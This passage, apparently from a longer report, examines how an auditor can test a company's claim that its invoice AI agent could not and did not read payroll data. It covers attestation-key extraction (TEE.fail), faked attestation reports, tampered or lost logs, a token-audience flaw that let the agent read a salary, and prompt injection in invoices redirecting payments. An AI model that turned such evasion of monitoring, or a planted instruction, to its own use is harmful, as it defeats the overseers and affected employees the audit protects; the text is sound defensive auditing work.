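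In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid report for code that isn't running in a TEE. They also got AI workloads without TEE protection to pass Nvidia's attestation. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000.

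Schneier notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That is a serious obstacle for an outside thief, but a company that owns the server already controls both the kernel and the hardware. If the invoice company keeps the broker in its own server room, the regulator should give the attestation report little weight, because the company could run a version that omits payroll reads from the log and submit a report for the unmodified version. The company's security staff can still use attestation to detect a remote intruder who has replaced the broker's software.

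Software updates are unlikely to solve this soon. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their TEEs.

The alternative is to keep the machine away from anyone with a reason to cheat. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud provider whose data centers are hard for either side to enter. The auditor then needs evidence of where the machine is, because an ordinary report doesn't contain its location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) warns that a company could forward the auditor's questions to a machine somewhere else.

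*Proof of Cloud* combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data center to establish where the code is running. Intel is working on a related method. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. An auditor could reject any report from a machine without such a statement. Some operators of blockchain systems are instead building lists of individual processors known to be in secure locations.

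With any of these methods, the regulator has to trust the cloud provider not to tamper with its own hardware for a customer. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering. That is a reasonable assumption for a mid-sized company's payroll records, but a weaker one if the provider is also the company under investigation. The timing of the reports also matters, because someone who extracts a signing key in June could use it to sign a report that appears to describe March. The auditor therefore needs reports collected during March, each with a random number that the auditor chose at the time.

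## How an auditor tests a claim of restricted access

The company states that "the agent could not read payroll records in March and did not read them." An auditor may be unable to test this statement, even with checkpoints, a broker's log and attestation reports for that month, because it doesn't define payroll records or specify what evidence would disprove it. If the company settles these points after the auditor has read the logs, it can choose the answers that suit it.

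### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that applies, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which sets out what the records must show for each verdict

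"A person approves every external email" sounds precise, but it names no policy version, period, record or writer.

The auditor reaches one of three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if authenticated records show that the agent broke the policy even once. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions complied with the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

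A claim of restricted access covers every action, so one forbidden read of a salary record disproves it, even if the other 9,999 reads were permitted. A log of 10,000 permitted reads confirms the claim only if the auditor can rule out an unrecorded violation.

When a violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, a record of the action isn't enough to contradict the claim of restricted access. The auditor also needs a complete log of approvals, going back to the earliest date anyone could have approved the action, because an approval that seems to be missing may be in a lost file.

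Zhao has not tested the method. A test would plant known violations in a set of complete records, delete some of the records, and count how often people still reached the right verdict.

### Rewriting the company's statement

The company first has to list the payroll data it means: the payroll database, the "finance-payroll" export bucket and the nightly backup. It can then replace its sentence with two auditable claims:

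| | Claim 1: could not | Claim 2: did not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Payroll rule, version 4: no credential the invoice agent can use may open the listed data | Payroll rule, version 4: the invoice agent may not read the listed data |
| Scope | All settings in force from 1 to 31 March | All reads of the listed data from 1 to 31 March |
| Records and their writers | Starting settings and later changes (the authorization server and cloud platform); the agent's credentials and permitted addresses (the broker) | Database reads (the payroll database); reads of exports and backups (the storage service); the agent's requests (the broker) |
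| Supported if | The history is complete and no setting let the agent read the data by any route | The read logs are complete and every read belongs to somebody else |
| Contradicted if | Any setting allowed a read, or one of the agent's credentials opened the data | Any authenticated read belongs to the agent |

Zhao wrote the three verdicts for claims about actions. They also work for Claim 1 if the auditor treats each period between settings changes as one item to check.

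The list of payroll data leaves out the monthly salary transfers on bank statements, which the agent must read to match payments. The two claims are therefore narrower than the employee's question, and the company should tell the regulator about the exclusion.

For Claim 2, the auditor should start from the payroll reads and look for the agent among them. Starting from the agent's own log would only confirm that the reads it lists took place. Accountants call this choice of starting point the direction of testing. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence, gives a similar example of an auditor who suspects that a company has left debts out of its books. Checking the recorded debts would not reveal the missing ones, so the auditor should look at unpaid invoices and later payments.

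### Four states of the evidence

The verdicts depend on what the auditor receives. Here are four alternative versions of March:

| Evidence | Claim 1: could not | Claim 2: did not | What would settle an open claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the settings on 31 March | Undecidable | Undecidable | All changes since 1 March; the payroll read logs |
| Complete records that match | Supported | Supported | Nothing more needed |
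| A payroll read by the agent, without a grant | Contradicted | Contradicted | Nothing more needed |
| Complete records except for one lost hour | Undecidable | Undecidable | Copies of that hour's permission changes and payroll reads |

If an auditor has only the access settings from 31 March, a solver can use them to show that the agent had no access to payroll that day. The settings don't show whether it had access on the other 30 days of March, and they don't record what the agent read.

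The matching records take more work. The auditor starts with the settings of 1 March, applies every logged change, and gets the settings of 31 March. The logs agree with checkpoints that an outside firm collected every hour, and the solver finds that the settings did not allow the agent to read payroll after any change. The database and storage logs contain 2,140 reads of the listed data, and the auditor traces each one to a payroll clerk or the backup program. The broker's log contains no request from the agent for payroll. The auditor can now support both claims, but should state that this assumes the company listed every copy of the data, the network blocked other routes, and the databases logged every read.

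In the version with the payroll read, the database log shows that the agent's token was used to read the salary of employee 88 at 11:20 on 18 March, and the broker's log shows that the agent sent the request. The authorization server had never issued a grant for payroll. The agent had sent its purchase-order token, which the database accepted because it checked the token's signature but not its audience. The broker had let the request through because the payroll and purchase-order systems shared one address. Claim 1 fails even though the permission settings were correct all month.

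The auditor can reach these verdicts without the missing grant, because Claim 2 rules out all payroll reads. If the company had claimed only that the agent never read payroll without approval from personnel, the auditor would have to confirm that the log of grants was complete.

If the broker had no matching request, somebody else might have stolen and used the token. Claim 1 would still be false, because one of the agent's credentials had given access to payroll. The auditor could not decide claim 2 until another record, such as the caller's network address, showed who had sent the request.

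In the last version, a storage migration destroyed all entries on the company's log server for 14:00 to 15:00 on 24 March. The gap is not evidence of a violation. The cloud provider may still hold a copy of the permission changes. For Claim 2, a broker log stored elsewhere would show whether the agent had requested payroll, provided the agent had no other route to it. If the migration had destroyed only the read logs, evidence for Claim 1 could have filled the gap, since an agent that could not read payroll during that hour did not read it. The decision rule should allow for this in advance.

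Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict, because a company whose log contains a salary read is better off losing the log and getting "undecidable" than producing it and getting "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information. In financial audits, missing information can count as evidence. FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), the UK edition of the same standard, gives the example of managers who refuse to make a statement that the auditor has requested. The company made the claim about payroll, so a regulator can reasonably treat that claim as unproven and ask what happened to the missing hour.

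### What the company can tell the regulator

None of these four versions includes the two openings the solver found earlier, one from 12 to 13 March and one on 20 March. Either opening alone contradicts Claim 1.

Claim 2 may still hold. If the read logs are complete and show no reads by the agent, the company can tell the regulator that the agent had access to payroll for about 26 hours in March, on two occasions, and read nothing. But the company wrote this version of the claim after seeing the evidence, so the auditor should report it alongside the failed claim, not in place of it.

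### Approving the exact action

Some companies claim instead that an agent uses restricted data only when a person approves. Zhao uses an invented firm, whose agent emails documents, to illustrate the difficulty of testing this claim. The firm's policy requires a person to approve in advance a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. One email complied with this policy because the authorization server recorded the user's approval four seconds before the mail gateway recorded delivery, and both records show the same recipient and hash.

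The agent sent another email to a press address after the user apparently clicked "confirm" in its chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log shows no grant for it. If that log is complete, the email contradicts the firm's claim. The click may have been genuine, but the only record of it comes from the agent's side.

An approval also has to cover the action's arguments, the values that determine what it does. If a grant says only "send email", the approval record is the same whether the document goes to the firm's lawyer or to a stranger. Zhao proves that an auditor who must never give a wrong verdict can't support the claim from such records.

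Suppose the personnel department lets an invoice agent read employee 88's bank details to correct one payment. If the grant is for "payroll, read", the agent can read every salary in the company without exceeding its approval. The grant should specify the employee, the field and an expiry time. A payment approval should also specify the amount and the bank account. Otherwise, malicious instructions in an invoice could lead the agent to change the account after a clerk has approved the payment.

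A clerk could approve a list of 40 payments at once, and the auditor could still check each payment against the list. Requiring a separate click for every action would encourage people to approve without reading.

### What a sample can show

Auditors often test a sample instead of every item. Suppose the agent made 10,000 reads in March, and the auditor picks 300 at random and finds no violations. If a share *p* of all the reads were violations, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

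*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that violations made up less than about 1% of the reads. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the sample size.) But 1% of 10,000 reads is 100 violations, and a sample of 300 is very likely to miss a small number of them:

| Violations among 10,000 reads | Chance that a sample of 300 misses them all |
|---|---|
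| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single violation among the 10,000 reads, the auditor would have to check 9,500 of them. Testing a claim that something never happened therefore requires checking every item. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence for public companies, gives examples of when an auditor might do this, such as when software can do the checking. That applies here because a simple query can find every payroll read in the log.

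The auditor might also choose to look closely at the 26 hours when payroll was open. This is a good way to find violations, but the PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to project the results of such a selection to the whole population, so a clean result for 12 March isn't evidence that no violation occurred on the 24th.

Random samples are still useful for questions that need human judgment. An auditor could read 300 purchase-order lookups to estimate how often the agent looked up orders unrelated to the invoice it was processing. An estimate of "less than 1%" may be good enough for that question.

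### What an assurance engagement adds

Zhao's verdicts are not professional opinions. If the regulator wants one, the company can hire an accounting firm for an assurance engagement, in which a practitioner tests a statement so that other people can rely on it. Zhao adapted the definition of an auditable claim from ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance engagements on statements other than past financial accounts.

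Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition, a practitioner may accept the work only if they expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence and the criteria for judging the statement are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If the company refuses to hand over the payroll database's log, and the practitioner believes this would prevent them from reaching any conclusion, they must decline the work unless the law requires them to accept it.

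The standard offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the agent did not read the listed payroll data in March." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports whether anything has come to their attention suggesting that the statement is wrong.

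A limited-assurance report on this claim may rest on little more than a log search that found no payroll reads, so a regulator could easily read too much into the phrase "nothing came to our attention." To give reasonable assurance, a practitioner also has to understand the company's controls over the records and verify that those controls exist, which takes more than asking staff. If other tests can't provide enough evidence, the practitioner has to test whether the controls worked, probably including whether the payroll database logged every read.

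ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains that practitioners can give reasonable assurance but not absolute assurance, because the risk of a wrong conclusion is never zero.

Practitioners also consider materiality, meaning whether an error would matter to the people who rely on the report. Zhao leaves this out, so a single payroll read contradicts Claim 2 even if the agent saw only a department code. A practitioner might consider that read too trivial to affect the opinion. The company and the practitioner should therefore agree at the start that any read of a salary or bank account is material.

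The company can't avoid a bad result by changing the terms of the engagement partway through. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner may agree to new terms only with reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence gathered before the change. If the evidence is insufficient, as with the lost hour, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

### Controls at a date and over a period

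A company that uses someone else's agent platform or payroll service may receive a SOC 2 report from the provider. This is an accountant's opinion on the provider's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* notes that a Type 1 report doesn't assess whether the controls worked. A Type 2 report covers both design and operation over a period, commonly 12 months but sometimes as few as six or as many as 18.

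A Type 1 report dated 31 March therefore has the same weakness as the screenshot of the company's settings. A Type 2 report for the whole year would cover the 12th, but the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) states that the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls provided reasonable assurance that the provider met its commitments. An administrator's mistake that lasted 19 hours might appear in the report as one exception in a test of access changes, or the accountant's sample might miss it.

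A Type 2 report has to list the tests performed and their results, and this list is the most useful part for an auditor. The auditor can check whether any of the tests covered the agent's credentials, the broker or the logging of payroll reads. They should also check whether the report covers the controls of the provider's own suppliers, because a provider can leave these out of its system description. For example, an agent platform's report might not cover the cloud service that stores its logs.

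Use of a SOC 2 report is restricted to people who know enough about the system. That group can include a regulator but probably not the employee who complained.

### Which evidence counts for more

ISA 500 and AS 1105 were written for audits of financial accounts, but their rules about reliability also suit access claims:

| Evidence that the agent did not read payroll | Rule in the standards |
|---|---|
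| The auditor queries the payroll database | Evidence that an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly |
| An outside payroll firm sends its log to the auditor | A knowledgeable, independent source is more reliable than an internal one |
| The company forwards the outside firm's log | AS 1105 tells the auditor to find out how the company handled the file, and to test either for changes or the controls against them |
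| The company supplies its own broker's log | Internal records are more reliable when the controls over them work; AS 1105 tells the auditor to test accuracy and completeness, or the controls over both |
| An administrator says that it never happened | Asking staff is not sufficient on its own |

These are generalizations, and the standards don't combine them into a single ranking. An independent source may not know enough. For example, a model provider can confirm what text it received but may not be able to tell whether a number in it was somebody's salary.

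The new rule about forwarded files applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An auditor can easily test the log export for changes if the outside payroll firm signs it.

Both standards also warn that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. A million signed entries from the harness have the same weakness as a thousand, because the harness determined what was recorded. The FRC adds that consistent evidence from different sources usually gives more assurance than the same items considered individually.

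An auditor can also ask a third party for written confirmation, including confirmation that something does not exist. IAASA gives the example of confirming that there is no side agreement that would change how a company reports its revenue. For the payroll claim, the auditor could ask an outside payroll host to confirm that it had no other accounts through which the company's systems could read salaries. This would help the auditor check that the list of credentials is complete, which is one of the hardest parts of Claim 1.

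The FRC warns that some electronic records can't be retrieved after a certain period, so an auditor may have to ask a company to keep them. If the broker deletes its log after 60 days, entries from early March will disappear in early May, so the regulator should ask the company to preserve them as soon as the employee complains in April.

The international standard ISA 500, which is under revision, currently requires auditors to "consider" the relevance and reliability of information. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper, explains that the proposed text would require them to "evaluate" both. It lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability, and leaves auditors to judge which ones matter in each case. For the payroll logs, completeness and authenticity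 would matter most.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standard, is accepting comments until 15 December 2026, according to its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. It plans to finish the new text in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The text would apply to financial periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so the existing standard will remain in force until around 2029.

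### Whether the auditor is independent

These tests depend on the auditor being willing to report bad news. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners may accept an engagement only if they have no reason to doubt that they will meet the independence requirements. Many companies use compliance tools to collect the evidence for a SOC 2 report, and KPMG warns that an auditor may have a business relationship with the tool's supplier. Citing an April 2026 article in the *Journal of Accountancy*, KPMG says the most common threats to independence in such arrangements are undue influence and self-interest.

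For example, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a March 2026 dispute in which an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance-software startup, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and sending customers to audit firms that approved them without proper testing. The allegations are unproven. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputed them and attributed similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates.

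A regulator who doubts the auditor can repeat part of the work. The regulator can easily rerun the query that lists every read of payroll data in March, and can check the log it searches against checkpoints obtained directly from the outside firm that holds them.

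## What laws and standards require of logs and access controls

A regulator can rerun the payroll query only if the company still has its March logs. No single law requires every operator to keep such logs. An operator's duty depends on its industry, the agent's purpose and the data the agent handles. Some of the relevant texts are laws, one applies through contracts, and the guidance specific to agents is not binding.

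### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties only for high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Its Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, that can make an AI system high-risk when it is part of a regulated product. Because the Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders probably falls into neither group, even if it can open the whole payroll database. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk.

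Article 12 is a design requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
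- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The provider is the organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses it.

The Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act sets no minimum fields for the applicant-ranking agent, so its provider could argue that a log of rankings and errors is enough, without an entry for every file the agent opened.

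Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that the system generates, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for 10 years after the system's release, so an authority may still have a description of the logging system years after the logs have been deleted.

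Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control. If a vendor hosts the agent's harness, the deployer may have only the entries the vendor lets it export. An authority can demand a provider's logs with a reasoned request, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to cooperate with authorities. A company should still specify in its contract who keeps which log and for how long.

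A company can also become a provider without building an agent. If it buys a general office agent and starts using it to rank applicants, Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor must then give the company information and technical access, unless the vendor clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. If the vendor's contract includes that term, the company could be responsible for the logging in software it can't change.

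### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I products is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The changes did not alter the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

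Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt until their designs change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. An operator that replaces its agent's model and tools every few months may struggle to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

### What the Act does not require

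Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act do not mention tamper evidence, independent records or separate credentials, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They do not rule out keeping logs in a plain text file that any administrator can edit.

Article 15 may fill part of this gap. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. That might require a provider to protect the log from intruders, but the wording doesn't cover the operator's own administrators.

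The 2026 amendments also let some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That law comes closer to requiring the evidence needed to support a claim about access, because products must record relevant internal activity, including access to data. But products must also let users opt out of this recording, so an auditor would have to check whether anybody had done so in March.

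The Act's retention duties also cover only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. The payroll database is a separate system, so these articles don't require the company to keep the database's read log, even though that log is the best evidence that an agent did not read payroll.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a European standard can be presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The EU has not yet cited the draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*). The European standards body CEN sent the draft to its national members for comment in May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about six months to apply it.

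Under the draft, providers decide which events to log by considering how their system could cause harm. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until somebody can identify it, which may take much longer than six months. For example, a rejected applicant might not suspect discrimination for a year. The draft also has a clause on log protection and privacy, where any requirement on tamper evidence would naturally belong.

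It defines an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing approval could be something to log. It defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, which is broader than the cryptographic sense of unchanged entries. A vendor that advertises "log integrity" may mean only that the log uses a hash chain, so an auditor should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. Verifying both would not by itself show that the system's access was restricted. For example, an agent that looked up current employees' salaries while ranking applicants might still be working within its intended purpose.

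CEN's draft takes some requirements from an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common logging capabilities and a shared structure for log information. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) was open for a vote from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. It has since moved to a final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body, lists that draft for adoption in Europe. The catalogue page for the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. Neither standard will be binding in itself, and a provider can comply with the Act in other ways.

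### Rules already in force

Older rules already reach automated access in some industries, although their authors mostly had people and ordinary software in mind.

**Securities firms.** Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the electronic records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, it accepted only write-once storage. A firm can now instead keep a time-stamped audit trail of every creation, change and deletion of a record, as long as it can re-create the original. If a firm's agent emails a client about a trade, the firm has to preserve the email in one of these two ways. The audit trail doesn't have to include reads, so a firm could comply without knowing how often its agent had opened a client's file.

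**Card payments.** The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), version 4.0.1, comes closest to producing the evidence an access claim needs. Card companies impose it by contract on businesses that handle card data. It limits application and system accounts to the access they need and, if a person could also log in to such an account, forbids writing its password into a script or configuration file. The log must record individual users' access to card data, failed access attempts, changes to credentials, and every time somebody stops or pauses the log.

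That last requirement helps show whether a log is complete, because a deliberate gap should itself leave an entry. The standard also requires companies to copy logs promptly to a central server or other storage that is hard to alter, and to run software that raises an alert if existing entries change. The company usually owns the central server too, so this does little to reassure a regulator who suspects the company. The phrase "individual users" may not cover agents, but a company should log its agents' reads anyway, since it will need those records if anyone asks what the agents read.

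The US HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information, requires organizations to allow access only to people and "software programs" that they have granted access rights. Its audit-controls standard requires them to record and examine activity in systems that hold this information, but doesn't specify which fields to record or how to protect the log. Organizations must keep the documentation the rule requires for six years, though it is debatable whether that includes raw logs. The US health department proposed a much more detailed version of the rule in January 2025, so an auditor should check which text applied during the period under review.

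US federal agencies must use NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls that other organizations can adopt voluntarily or take on through a contract. Its audit controls require each record to show what happened, when and where, the source, the outcome, and who or what was involved. Agencies must protect all audit records from unauthorized changes. For high-impact systems, they also need cryptographic protection, a copy on a physically separate system, and evidence tying an action to a person or to "a process acting on behalf of" one. Write-once media are optional. The catalog's identification controls also require agencies to link such processes to the users they act for.

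The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law behind the employee's complaint, covers the invoice company's payroll, which these four rules normally would not. It requires the company to have security appropriate to the risk and to be able to demonstrate that it complies. It doesn't prescribe a read log, so a company without one may not have broken any specific logging rule, but it will have very little evidence of compliance to show the regulator.

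Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police to log who consulted or disclosed personal data in automated systems, with the time and the justification. It is one of the few general rules that specifically require logging when data is read.

| Text and status | Separate credentials | Log content | Protection from change | Independent copy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
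| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (law, not yet applicable) | Not mentioned in the logging articles | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; fixed fields only for remote biometric identification | Not mentioned in the logging articles | Not required | At least six months, subject to other law |
| GDPR (law) | Not specified | Not specified, but the company must be able to demonstrate compliance | Appropriate security for personal data, including data in logs | Not required | No longer than necessary |
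| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) (law for broker-dealers) | Not covered | Creation, changes and deletion of required records, if the firm uses the audit-trail option | Write-once storage, or an audit trail that can restore the original | A backup or other redundancy, which the firm may run itself | Mostly three or six years, depending on the record |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (contract) | Least privilege for system accounts; limits on stored passwords | Access to card data, failed attempts, credential changes, pauses in logging | Restricted access and alerts on changes | Central server or storage that is hard to alter | 12 months, with the latest three readily available |
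| HIPAA Security Rule (law for US health data) | Access rights for people and programs; unique user identifiers | Activity in systems with health data; no list of fields | No specific rule for logs | Not required | No specific period for logs |
| NIST SP 800-53 (binding on US agencies) | Unique user identities, linked to processes acting for them | Event, time, place, source, outcome and identities | Required; cryptographic for high-impact systems | Separate system for high-impact systems | Set by the agency |
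| IETF agent-identity draft (not binding) | One identifier per agent, with a credential that expires | Seven minimum items | Tamper evidence | Not required | Set by the operator |

None of these texts requires a company to give its log, or a checkpoint, to a party that it doesn't control. The SEC's rule comes closest, because it requires a broker-dealer to name a senior officer or an outside party who undertakes to give regulators its records. That helps if the firm refuses to cooperate, but not if someone altered a record before it reached the protected storage.

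### Guidance written for agents

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the basis for the IETF's current work on agent identity, is stricter about logs than the AI Act. Operators must be able to reconstruct what an agent did and what authorization it had at the time, and the audit records must be tamper-evident. Each log has to cover at least these items:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system it was acting for, if any
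- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related entries
- any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that affected the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

The last item is useful for the claim that the agent could not read payroll, because it helps show when mistaken access ended. The list would still leave gaps in the invoice company's evidence, because it covers decisions and their withdrawal but not every change to the rules behind them, which a history of permissions also needs. The audit requirements also don't specify who should hold the proof that a log is unchanged, so an operator might try to satisfy them with checkpoints it keeps itself.

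Zhao points out that "MUST" in such a draft sets a condition for people who implement it but creates no legal duty. The version that the working group adopted keeps the tamper-evidence requirement but lets each operator set its own compliance criteria. According to Zhao, OWASP, a software-security foundation, goes further in its 2026 list of top risks for agents by asking operators to log the arguments missing from the IETF list, such as an email's recipient.

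*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, deals more directly with who writes the record. It proposes that users' systems, agents and services each record their own side of an interaction. A service logs the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported sending. A separate audit store collects the records, which share an identifier so that an auditor can match them.

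One of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's four record types covers changes in authorization, including grants, approvals, narrowing, withdrawal and expiry. Read in order, these entries show what an agent was allowed to do at any moment of a run, which is the history required to support the claim about March. The architecture can still give weak evidence, because it lets the same organization run both the agent and the recorder. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the two could then collude, and suggest using an independent recorder or registering the records in an outside transparency log. That version of the draft expired on 19 November 2026.

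NIST's NCCoE has accepted feedback without a deadline since it released its summary of comments on the concept paper. It has not yet decided whether a demonstration project is the best response, so this work has produced no requirements that operators could follow or auditors could test.

There is more agreement on the broad principles. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, starting with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability under design and development. Putting these at the design stage suits the payroll case, because a company that adds read logging in April can't obtain records for March. The companion report draws on the practices of leading developers and warns that the evidence behind the principles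 varies in maturity. The consensus describes itself as scientific and "not a policy document", so no regulator can enforce it.

### When the log exposes personal data

A fuller log is better evidence, but it can also become another copy of the data it is supposed to protect. Suppose the harness of the company's payroll agent saves the complete result of every tool call, including every salary the agent looks up. Every administrator who can open the log can then read those salaries, and the company has to add the log to its list of payroll data. If the invoice agent can search old logs to find out why a payment failed, it can also read payroll data in them.

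The GDPR requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A log may contain personal data about staff as well as about the people whose records an agent handles. If entries name the clerk who approved each payment, they also show when the clerk worked, how quickly they approved payments and how often they made mistakes. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law requires otherwise.

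Deleting logs early can hurt the same people, such as an employee who complains in April and needs the records from March. The GDPR partly addresses this by letting a company refuse an erasure request for data it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. These exceptions don't justify keeping every log indefinitely in case somebody complains.

One partial answer is to log only the fields needed for a check. To test whether the invoice agent read payroll, the database log has to show the caller, the table, the time and a request identifier, but it doesn't have to include salaries. A privacy control in NIST's catalog similarly limits personal information in audit records to items identified in a privacy risk assessment. The fields needed depend on the claim, however. If the company says that the agent read only employee 88's bank details, the log also has to identify the employee and the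 field. The company should therefore decide what it will claim before it decides which fields to leave out.

Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an access token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. A full token may contain details about the user, and a thief could copy an ordinary one from the log and reuse it. The auditor needs only the identifier to match records.

A log can also store hashes of an action's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. For short values such as employee numbers, the company needs a keyed hash, and the people who read the log must not have the key. The GDPR still applies to the hashed data, because the company can link it to a person. The auditor also needs to get the original value from another system.

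A company can also keep different parts of a log for different periods. It might keep full queries for 60 days, and the caller, table and time for 13 months. If the employee complained in April, the company could suspend deletion to preserve the full queries from March. If the employee complained in December, the auditor could still tell whether the agent had read the payroll table, but perhaps not whose salary it had retrieved.

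Finally, the company can restrict what people use the log for. The Law Enforcement Directive allows police access logs to be used only for purposes such as checking that data processing was lawful, keeping data secure and supporting criminal proceedings. A similar internal rule would bar managers from using the invoice log to rate their clerks. Staff might then have less reason to oppose detailed logging.

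### Meeting a logging duty without proving the claim

Suppose it is 2028 and the company's applicant-ranking agent falls under the AI Act. Its log records each run, any errors and the final ranking. The company keeps the log for seven months on a server where two administrators can edit it. A rejected applicant who used to work for the company then alleges that the agent read the medical notes in their old personnel file.

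The company may have met its logging duties in full, but it can't answer the allegation. The agent's log doesn't list the files it opened, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the administrators changed the log. The Act's logging articles didn't require the company to turn on read logging in the personnel system, and it never did. Nobody can therefore determine whether the agent read the notes, even if the company has a certificate of compliance with Article 12.

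Another company could support the same claim with strong evidence for a few months by routing its agent through a broker, logging every read in the personnel system and sending hourly checkpoints to an outside firm. If it deleted all its logs after five months, and no other law required the deletion, it would breach Article 26(6) even if its agent had never opened a restricted file.

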